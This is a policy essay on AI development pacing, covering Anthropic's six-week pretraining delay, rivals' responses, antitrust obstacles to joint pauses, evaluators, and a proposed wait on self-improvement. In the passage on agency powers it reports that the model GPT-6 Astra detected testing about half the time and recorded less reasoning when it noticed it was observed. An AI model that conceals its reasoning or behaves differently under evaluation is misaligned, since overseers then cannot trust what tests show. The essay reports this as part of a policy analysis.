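Jacob Coxon had three years of this scarce experience, having worked on pretraining at OpenAI and Anthropic. He resigned from Anthropic on 9 September and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", in a post reproduced in am730's *OpenAI據報擬放慢研發AI 阿特曼冀業界跟隨* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, replied that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He thought Anthropic was doing all it could but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Posts of this kind had more than 150 million views, according to Știrile ProTV's *Sam Altman, pregătit să tragă frâna dezvoltării IA*, which cites Bloomberg.

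Rotblat also left a project he had come to think was wrong, but the authorities told him not to explain why to his colleagues. Coxon could tell everyone why he left, so his departure had much more influence. But Anthropic also lost a researcher who wanted more caution, and his replacement may be more willing to go fast.

That week Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company might slow down and that he hoped others would join it, though he expected some to refuse. OpenAI had already paused training in August, and Altman said he had discussed controlling the pace of AI with White House officials as early as July, so Coxon alone can't be credited with this. Staff pressure probably strengthened a case managers were already considering.

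### The rival chiefs agree

Amodei published his first essay on 12 September. Altman soon replied that he agreed and that pacing had been "a primary topic" at OpenAI for weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. He promised to match Anthropic's offer to admit embedded evaluators. Musk wrote "Dario is right", which Outlook India notes does not endorse any particular policy. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Hassabis also expressed support.

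Two days later Altman explained what he meant. Exame's *Podemos perder o controle para a IA se corrida superar segurança* (2026) quotes him as saying that pacing meant AI should progress more slowly than it otherwise could, not that it should stop. He said that monitoring and safety cases, which are detailed arguments that a system is safe, had "significant costs". He also said that competition between American companies could not justify recklessness, and that they should do what they could themselves before asking governments for help. It is notable that the head of OpenAI rejected the excuse that a rival leaves him no choice.

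If the companies are in an assurance game, such statements could help, provided the other side believes them. But they are easy to make, and none of the chiefs said how much time he would give up. OpenAI's decision later that month to stop training was better evidence of willingness to slow down, because it delayed OpenAI's work regardless of what Anthropic did next.

The chiefs did not turn their agreement into a joint slowdown. Amodei wrote that some of the most useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Trump rejected a slowdown, and China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Any developer that wanted to slow down that autumn had to do so alone, without knowing what the others would do.

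### What six weeks cost

On 30 November, Amodei called Anthropic's delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies were "rarely more than a few months apart". He said their lead over Chinese models was rarely more than 6 to 12 months. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage.

The following table shows how much six weeks would reduce leads of different lengths, assuming that rivals continue at full speed and the next model comes out a full six weeks late.

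| Lead before the delay | Share of the lead lost | Lead afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| One month | All of it | None, and the rival is nearly two weeks ahead |
| Three months | 46% | 7 weeks |
| Six months | 23% | 20 weeks |
| Twelve months | 12% | 46 weeks |

If "a few months" means three, Anthropic would give up nearly half its lead over an American rival. Amodei says the gap is rarely larger than that lead, so Anthropic would usually lose at least as large a share. He is right that this is a real sacrifice.

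Anthropic has much more room to slow down relative to Chinese developers. Even if its lead over them is six months, the low end of Amodei's range, a six-week delay would leave more than three-quarters of it. Fear of China is therefore a poor reason to refuse a single delay of that length, though four would use up almost all of the lead.

The actual loss is probably smaller than the table shows, for two reasons. First, according to Profile's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель*, Anthropic continued smaller-scale research, which Amodei says in a footnote will win back some of the lost time but far from all of it. If it won back two weeks, Anthropic would lose 31 per cent of a three-month lead instead of 46 per cent.

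OpenAI's own pauses also helped. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post thinks safety problems slowed OpenAI by about the same amount that autumn. This is only a guess, but if it is right, the two companies slowed down together without an agreement, and Anthropic lost time only to companies other than OpenAI, its closest rival.

On the other hand, developers may now lose more progress with each week of delay than they used to. The evaluator METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, six weeks of full-speed work would achieve as much as 12 weeks did a year earlier. METR's range was 1.3 to 3 times as fast, so six weeks could equal 8 to 18 weeks at the earlier pace.

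Anthropic had withstood a longer delay earlier in the year. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical Tech Trenches blog post, quotes Amodei as writing in October that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Selected organisations had access from April, so the model was fully withheld for only part of that time. Anthropic still went on to complete the largest share sale in history, so it could surely withstand a delay of six weeks.

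The delay improves Anthropic's own safety more than it slows AI progress. If Anthropic is three months ahead, the next level of capability should arrive about six weeks later than it otherwise would. If Anthropic and OpenAI are tied, OpenAI may reach that level on time, in which case the delay will have no effect on the field. In either case, Anthropic's model weights should be harder to steal.

Amodei wanted a much longer delay in September, when he wrote that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Six weeks is 6 to 12 per cent of that time, even if every other company delays by the same amount.

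### Why the share price proves little

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on 30 November, to $106.45. There are several reasons to doubt that the essay caused the rise, so it may not show that investors reward caution, or even that they do not punish it.

As Tech Trenches points out, Anthropic had already disclosed the delay in its prospectus of 26 October, where it wrote that it had recently postponed pretraining a new model "for more than a month" to protect its weights from theft. Investors who read the prospectus therefore knew about the delay before they first bought shares. Anthropic also warned in it that safety measures could slow the company down relative to its competitors.

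Index funds also had to buy Anthropic shares that day, because MSCI, whose indexes many funds copy, was adding the company at the close of trading. The shares were up about 7 per cent in the morning, 11 per cent soon after one o'clock and nearly 16 per cent at the close. Buying by index funds, and by traders who expected it, would explain this steady rise better than an essay that everyone could read in the morning.

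The shares were also moving sharply without any announcement about safety. They had fallen to $73.85 on 25 November, according to Profile, and had recovered by 24 per cent at the last close before the essay came out. A similar jump the next day could easily have been unrelated to the essay.

The share price is enough to rule out a panic over the announcement. To learn more, we would have to compare Anthropic's shares with those of similar companies after several delays, but Anthropic had been listed for only 11 days and its closest rival was still private.

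### Was the delay real?

Tech Trenches calls Anthropic's delay in pretraining "a pause you cannot see", because nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or will see when pretraining starts. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggests that Anthropic may have just finished pretraining some models and planned to spend the next few weeks refining them anyway.

Anthropic probably didn't invent the safety reason entirely, since false statements in its prospectus could lead to lawsuits. Another commenter argues that an employee would expose a fake pause, which seems plausible at a company where many people joined because of its safety record. But neither point shows that safety was the only reason for the new date, and Amodei said that the delay was "primarily" for security and alignment.

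A developer short of computing power could have a commercial reason to postpone pretraining, because it could use the same chips to serve customers or finish other models. It would then be giving up less than it seemed to, and might have waited even without safety concerns. To rule this out for Anthropic, we would need to know how it used its chips in November and December.

The staff transfers may eventually help to settle the question. People who work on pretraining have less to do between training runs, so moving some of them to security for a few weeks would disrupt pretraining very little. If they are still there when pretraining resumes, Anthropic will be giving up more pretraining work for security.

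The 14-day wait is even harder to check. Anthropic exempts safety research and decides for itself what counts, although much of that work can also make a model more capable. Its embedded evaluators could inspect the records, but thezvi thinks developers have not given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, but according to Tech Trenches, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

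Critics also object to the timing of the essays. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay, and the second came 11 days after the company listed its shares. Some saw the first essay as marketing for the share sale. Tech Trenches concedes that it cannot prove anyone planned the timing. Anthropic releases models so often that almost anything it published about safety would appear close to a launch. The releases are better evidence of how limited the slowdown was, since Anthropic postponed a future model but kept releasing new ones.

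Another complaint is that slowing down protects established companies. This is a reasonable objection to some of the rules Amodei proposes, because a company that has just raised $81 billion can pay for tests and evaluators more easily than a small competitor. The objection does not apply to the delay itself, which gave smaller competitors six weeks to catch up.

In mid-September, Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, but unlike the other company heads, he implied that the industry did not need to slow down together. These positions are consistent if the main danger is an accident with a company's own model, which that company can prevent by waiting. But one company's delay does not help if the danger comes from the speed of the whole field. He may also have worried that an industry-wide slowdown would keep Meta behind the leading companies.

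### OpenAI's statement

Later on 30 November, OpenAI published a statement by Altman and Greg Brockman, but it did not offer a matching delay. The next day, Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, asked whether anyone else would slow down.

OpenAI's statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, proposed limits on how intelligent AI should become relative to people but set no threshold or timetable. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI said that its September pause had come at a "real competitive cost" and that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards. Anthropic had been in much the same position when it decided to delay pretraining.

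OpenAI gave its rivals some information that companies normally keep secret by publishing its models' scores for log-perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before (lower is better). The score fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and to about 0.76 when its models recently began to solve long-standing mathematical problems consistently. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* quotes Pachocki as admitting that this "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand".

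He hoped that developers could use such scores to agree when to slow down. The scores may be hard to compare, because companies train on different data and divide text into different units, and they don't reflect improvements made after pretraining. But publishing them was a real concession. Anthropic can wait longer if it learns that OpenAI is further behind than it feared, though it might hurry if OpenAI turns out to be very close.

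## Rules that bind rivals as well as the cautious firm

Publishing a score shows rivals how far a company has got, but it doesn't oblige anyone to wait. Since 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has allowed it to relax some safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them, as Rodriguez (2026) notes in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*. If the law held every competitor to the same safeguards, OpenAI would have no grounds to use that exception.

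### How losing an option can help

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a negotiator can gain by giving up options. In one example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller can't get more than $15,000 from anyone else. The buyer makes a binding bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Paying $17,000 would then cost him $22,000, so the seller knows he won't do it and does best to accept $16,000. The bet works only because the buyer can't call it off. Anthropic's promise to pause is less binding, because its board could rewrite it.

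In 1988 the political scientist Robert Putnam applied a similar idea to diplomacy, which he described as a two-level game. A head of government bargains with foreigners at one table and with legislators, ministries and interest groups at another, and needs a deal that both groups will accept. Putnam's main case was the Bonn economic summit of 1978, where West Germany agreed to stimulate its economy and the United States agreed to let its oil prices rise to world levels. Some officials in each country already wanted the policy that foreigners were demanding, but could not get it adopted at home until the international deal gave them the argument they needed.

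The head of an AI company has to deal with her directors, investors and staff as well as her rivals. Suppose she wants to wait 60 days before her researchers use a new model to build the next one. If the wait is her own idea, an investor can complain that the company is falling behind and look for someone faster to run it. If the law requires the wait, she can answer him without having to convince him that the model is dangerous, because her successor would have to wait too, and so would any American rival he might invest in instead.

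The delay would then fail the actor test, because anyone in her job would do the same. The law still gives her latitude, because she can now take the slower course and keep her job. It has taken a decision away from her, but only by removing an option she didn't want.

### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

American nuclear utilities bound themselves in this way after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979. They feared that another accident anywhere would destroy the industry. Within a year they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which, as Ferguson notes, every nuclear utility in the country joined. Its inspection teams, which include staff from other utilities, visit each plant about every two years and rate it from 1 to 5. The chief executives learn each other's ratings at a private annual meeting. The industry's insurer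 charges more to cover badly rated plants, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can shut a plant down.

INPO mainly loosened the constraint inside each company. A plant manager who wanted money for maintenance could warn his chief executive that, without it, he might face a poor rating in front of other chief executives and a higher insurance bill.

The institute still needed the regulator. INPO's inspectors criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. In March 1987 the commission closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner's directors a scathing letter about their senior managers, and the chief executive soon left. Joseph Rees tells this story in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994).

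AI companies are in a similar position to nuclear utilities, since one developer's accident can bring regulation or public anger on all of them. But most utilities sold electricity in separate territories, so they lost little by letting each other's engineers inspect their plants. OpenAI's engineers could hardly inspect Anthropic without learning secrets worth billions of dollars, so AI companies need inspectors from outside the industry.

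Ferguson quotes Andy Hall's list of what such schemes require: independent experts, a disadvantage to staying out, participation broad enough to prevent free-riding, and a regulator, insurer or court that gives the experts' judgments some force. INPO had all of these except full independence.

### Can competitors agree to slow down?

In June 2026 Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that Anthropic's lawyers might have good reason to advise against such a deal.

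The Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but condemn a few kinds without hearing any justification. Agreements to limit output are a standard example, and a joint pause is, on its face, an agreement by competitors not to make or sell something.

Even a court that heard the justification might reject it. An association of engineers once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court called this a "frontal assault" on the Sherman Act. Companies that lose such cases can owe three times the damage they caused. State attorneys general can sue even if federal officials choose not to.

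In *Coordinated Pausing*, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett propose that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and stop work on any that fail, and that other developers also stop work on similar models. They describe four versions of the scheme, and the table gives Felstead's view of the legal risk of each.

| Version | Who decides on a pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Each developer, under public pressure | Low, because nobody has agreed to anything |
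| Joint agreement | The developers together | High, because a court may see an illegal limit on output |
| Shared auditor | An auditor with a separate contract with each developer | Lower, but one company's failed test still stops another's work |
| Legal duty | Whoever enforces the law | Very low |

The delays at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 were voluntary. Terms such as inspections and penalties for cheating would make a pause more trustworthy, but they would also help a prosecutor prove that the companies had an agreement.

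Courts have good reason to be suspicious when competitors say they are cooperating for the public's benefit. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of using a joint research programme to hold back pollution controls, so that none of them would have to compete to build better ones.

Companies concerned about antitrust law can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to sue. The letter doesn't bind state attorneys general or private parties, and the department can change its mind. The department and the Federal Trade Commission have also opened an inquiry into new guidance on collaboration between competitors, which could explain when they may coordinate on safety.

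The Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic, offers stronger protection. It lets the president approve voluntary agreements that serve national defence, and companies that keep to them have a defence against antitrust claims. Medical suppliers used such an agreement to increase supply during the Covid pandemic, but it is unclear whether a court would accept an agreement to restrict supply. The president would also have to want the agreement, and Trump has refused to slow AI development.

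Congress could solve the antitrust problem by requiring a pause, since companies that obey a law are not conspiring. No cigarette maker would have given up television advertising alone, but in 1969 the companies offered to jointly stop advertising on television and radio if Congress protected them from antitrust suits. Congress instead banned the advertisements from January 1971, and the companies saved much of the money they had spent to take customers from each other.

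American courts also protect companies that lobby together for a law, even one that would restrict competition. So antitrust law may explain why AI companies have not agreed to pause, but not why any of them would oppose a rule that bound them all.

### State laws and the White House Accord

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. The largest developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, follow what they publish, and report serious incidents to the state. They may not punish safety staff who warn the authorities about a catastrophic danger. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

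These laws help a cautious leader a little with her rivals and rather more with her own organisation. Her rivals must also write down what they do. An employee who thinks managers are hiding a danger can go to the attorney general without resigning, whereas Coxon resigned before he spoke out.

California's penalties are tiny, however, at most $1 million per violation. Anthropic owes at least $45 billion a year for computing power, or about $1 million every 12 minutes. California also can't stop a company from training or releasing a model. Thezvi worries that companies will treat the required documents as paperwork, and points out that Anthropic wrote a separate framework to comply with SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. He doesn't see how to specify a risk report that xAI or Meta couldn't easily game.

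The White House Accord on Super Intelligence covers more of the industry but has even less force. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026 and committed to four layers of safety controls and audits. A chief executive can cite the president's support when investors question her spending on safety. But a company that breaks its commitments faces no penalty, so the Accord lacks the backstop that INPO had. Amodei welcomed it, but InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports his warning that one company breaking its voluntary commitments would be enough to endanger the public.

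Gan's model of three racing labs suggests that companies may respond to better safety by going faster. If every lab had to use 25 per cent of its computing power for safety research instead of 5 per cent, and the labs kept racing, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 per cent. But each lab would also raise the share it uses to make models more capable from 50 to 75 per cent, leaving no computing power to serve customers. Adding a common limit on speed would reduce the chance of catastrophe to about 4 per cent. The model leaves out the income that labs get from customers, so it probably exaggerates how much they would speed up. It is still a good reason not to rely on audits alone.

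### Evaluators inside the company

Amodei models his proposal for embedded evaluators on banking, where some government supervisors work alongside the staff of the banks they oversee. In a passage quoted by The Indian Express, he says evaluators can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows its stated practices. Evaluators loosen the constraint that rivals place on a leader, because a leader willing to slow down only if others do needs to know whether they have.

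Bank supervision is a mixed precedent. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from Federal Reserve supervisors, who had seen many of its problems but had not forced the bank to fix them in time.

Bank supervisors at least have legal powers, whereas METR examined Anthropic in autumn 2026 only because Anthropic invited it. According to WPXI, METR's researchers reviewed internal data, interviewed staff and concluded that much of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's work came from AI assistance. The finding bears directly on whether AI is starting to speed up its own development, and outsiders could not have learned it from Anthropic's products. But METR could not have ordered Anthropic to slow down, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence.

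Who pays the evaluators also matters. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. A firm that earns $200 million a year from a client has a strong reason not to offend it. The magazine also complains that METR gets some of its money from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president. That is a much weaker tie than a fee, and METR says it takes no money from AI companies.

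As a partial solution, Anthropic has asked Congress to require large developers to hire an evaluator with no financial ties to them, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook*. A system for rating and assigning evaluators would keep companies from choosing the most lenient one. Accenture would presumably not qualify unless the rule made an exception for the evaluator's own fee.

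### A speed limit on self-improvement

The legislation that Amodei outlined on 30 November would go further. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) sets out its five principles. Three concern risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would cover models a company uses only internally as well as those it sells. The other two would limit speed.

For the first 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve later ones, though it could use it for safety work. A government agency could extend the wait, and could also stop companies from training or deploying models above certain capability levels until their safeguards caught up. Amodei prefers this to a cap on the computing power companies devote to capabilities.

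A compulsory wait, like a compulsory review before release, sets a leader back much less than a voluntary one. Suppose company A finishes a model on 1 March and company B finishes an equally good one on 1 May.

| | A starts using its model for research | B starts using its model for research | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody waits | 1 March | 1 May | 61 days |
| Only A waits 60 days | 30 April | 1 May | 1 day |
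| Both wait 60 days | 30 April | 30 June | 61 days |

Anthropic's self-imposed 14-day delay would use up about a quarter of a 61-day lead. Amodei says even this is enough to stop a new model from immediately starting work on its successor, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

But the wait may not slow the whole field by much. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, applied it to a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project. A 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait delayed it by about four months, which is between a sixth and a third of the extra year or two Amodei hoped in September to gain. The effect is small because researchers would carry on with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. That explanation is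 probably right, though the forecast is uncertain.

A longer delay could reduce the risk much further. In Gan's model, the best common rule that delays the labs by no more than 12 months cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 47 per cent. An agency with the power to block training could in principle impose a delay of that length.

Companies could also avoid the wait by training a series of slightly better models, none of which counted as "much more capable" than the last. They could describe capability research as safety research. The agency would need evaluators inside the companies to catch either trick, because nobody can tell from outside what a model is working on.

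An agency with the power to block a model must decide what to do when it can't tell whether the model is safe. Rodriguez reports that outside testers reached this point with GPT-6 Astra. The model detected about half the time that it was being tested, and it wrote down less of its reasoning when it detected that someone was reading. OpenAI released it anyway. An agency that had to prove danger before blocking a release might have had to allow it too, whereas a law that required OpenAI to prove the model was safe would have made the company wait, perhaps for a long time.

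Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) suggests treating AI models like new drugs, with unrestricted research in the laboratory and strict tests before sale. That would be easier to enforce, but it would do nothing about accidents with unreleased models, such as the Hugging Face break-in. It would also let companies use each unreleased model to build the next one.

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, but Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects a chilly response from the White House to any bill they pass. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, counts at least 250 Democrats in the House and 56 in the Senate. A bill would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes required to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a veto would take at least 11 Republican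 senators and up to 40 House Republicans. A compulsory wait would be much harder to pass, but Wiblin thinks some narrower measures could attract that many votes, such as requiring companies to protect their model weights from theft, and possibly protecting whistleblowers.

Some critics want much more than a wait. Common Dreams reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control. A ban would give the head of every American company the same answer for investors, but it would face the same veto.

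### What Washington and Beijing could verify

American law can't make Chinese developers wait, so Amodei proposes holding China back. According to InfoCom, he wants the United States to block shipments of chips and chip-making equipment to China and cut off remote access from China to data centres. A longer American lead would give companies more room to be careful.

Amodei also wants the two governments to cooperate. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which he applauded. Axios reported that they had also agreed to hold a "super intelligence" dialogue. The New Indian Express describes four levels of cooperation in Amodei's September essay. The first is a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons, the third is a speed limit on self-improvement, modelled on the SALT agreements, and the fourth is a full pause.

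Compliance would be harder to check than it was under SALT. Satellites could count missile silos, but a data centre training a new model looks much the same from the air as one answering users' questions. Even METR, working inside Anthropic with its cooperation, could only estimate that development was between 1.3 and 3 times as fast as a year earlier. An inspector with an estimate that wide could not tell whether a company had broken a limit of twice the earlier speed.

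Governments would find it easier to verify limits on large training runs. Only a few factories make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could try to track where the chips go. The researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that chips should occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. Developers would keep a record of each run, and inspectors would check a sample of chips to see whether the snapshots matched the record. Each government would have to trust that the other had not tampered with the chips. The system would also miss much research on self-improvement, which companies can do in small experiments spread over many machines.

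Export controls may make China less willing to accept inspectors. Observer notes that China sees American company heads' calls for a slowdown as a coordinated effort to stop it from catching up. That view would fit a security dilemma, in which the controls that make American companies feel safe enough to slow down also give China a reason to hurry.

According to The New Indian Express, Amodei's essay describes a leader that pauses while the follower sprints to catch up. In the race model the newspaper uses, this ends when the follower comes to see a catastrophe as worse, rather than when it runs short of chips. If that is right, the hotline could matter more than it seems to. Chinese officials who received a full account of the Hugging Face break-in might worry more about what their own developers' models could do. Amodei's essay has three paragraphs on chips and one sentence about sharing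 such information with Beijing.

Ferguson argues for a wider détente between the United States and China based on AI arms control, and thinks that less competition between them would also ease the pressure on American companies. At the least, chief executives could no longer give Congress the excuse that any American rule would hand the lead to China.

### Who else would benefit

Critics say Amodei's rules would mainly benefit Anthropic. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries usually obtain regulation and shape it to suit themselves. The ban on cigarette advertising, for example, saved established companies money and made it harder for new brands to become known. In October 2026, a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress leaked. UA.News says one of the company's lobbyists then promised to revise it, including the part on whether federal rules would override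 state laws.

Amodei now wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause even when they follow the rules. A company seeking protection would not normally ask for either. UA.News also cites the economist Alex Tabarrok, who argues that regulatory capture usually happens slowly and in private, whereas the debate over AI is taking place in front of a wary public.

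The strength of the objection depends on the rule. Audits and licences favour large companies, because small ones have less revenue to pay for them. A waiting period requires little spending, and if it covers only the most capable models, smaller companies can catch up while the leaders wait. But a shorter lead would give the leaders less room for caution.

The American Conservative raises a concern about open models, which anyone can download and alter. A company can't make the people who download its model observe a waiting period or keep its safeguards in place, so an agency that insisted on effective safeguards might never allow a powerful open model. That would remove a cheap alternative to Anthropic and OpenAI. It might also speed up the race, since labs in Gan's model have less reason to hurry when everyone can use each other's findings. But published findings also reach foreign rivals,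 and nobody can recall an open model that turns out to be dangerous. The case for restricting open models is therefore strong for those capable enough that a mistake could be catastrophic, and weak for the rest.

An agency that can stop a training run could also abuse that power. Judge Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, and officials with the same motive could find reasons to block the company's next model. Published thresholds and a quick appeal to the courts would reduce this risk, though the D.C. Circuit's deference to the Pentagon suggests that judges might not scrutinise such decisions closely.

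Some arrangements that give a cautious leader more freedom give a reckless one just as much. Founder voting control lets Amodei and his co-founders delay training without asking investors, but it would also let Mark Zuckerberg, who controls most of the votes at Meta, ignore investors who wanted him to slow down. An antitrust exemption has a similar weakness, because executives who meet to discuss a pause could also discuss prices. A compulsory wait, by contrast, would stop a founder from skipping it. A founder who wanted to wait anyway would give up nothing, and she would know that her American rivals had to wait too.
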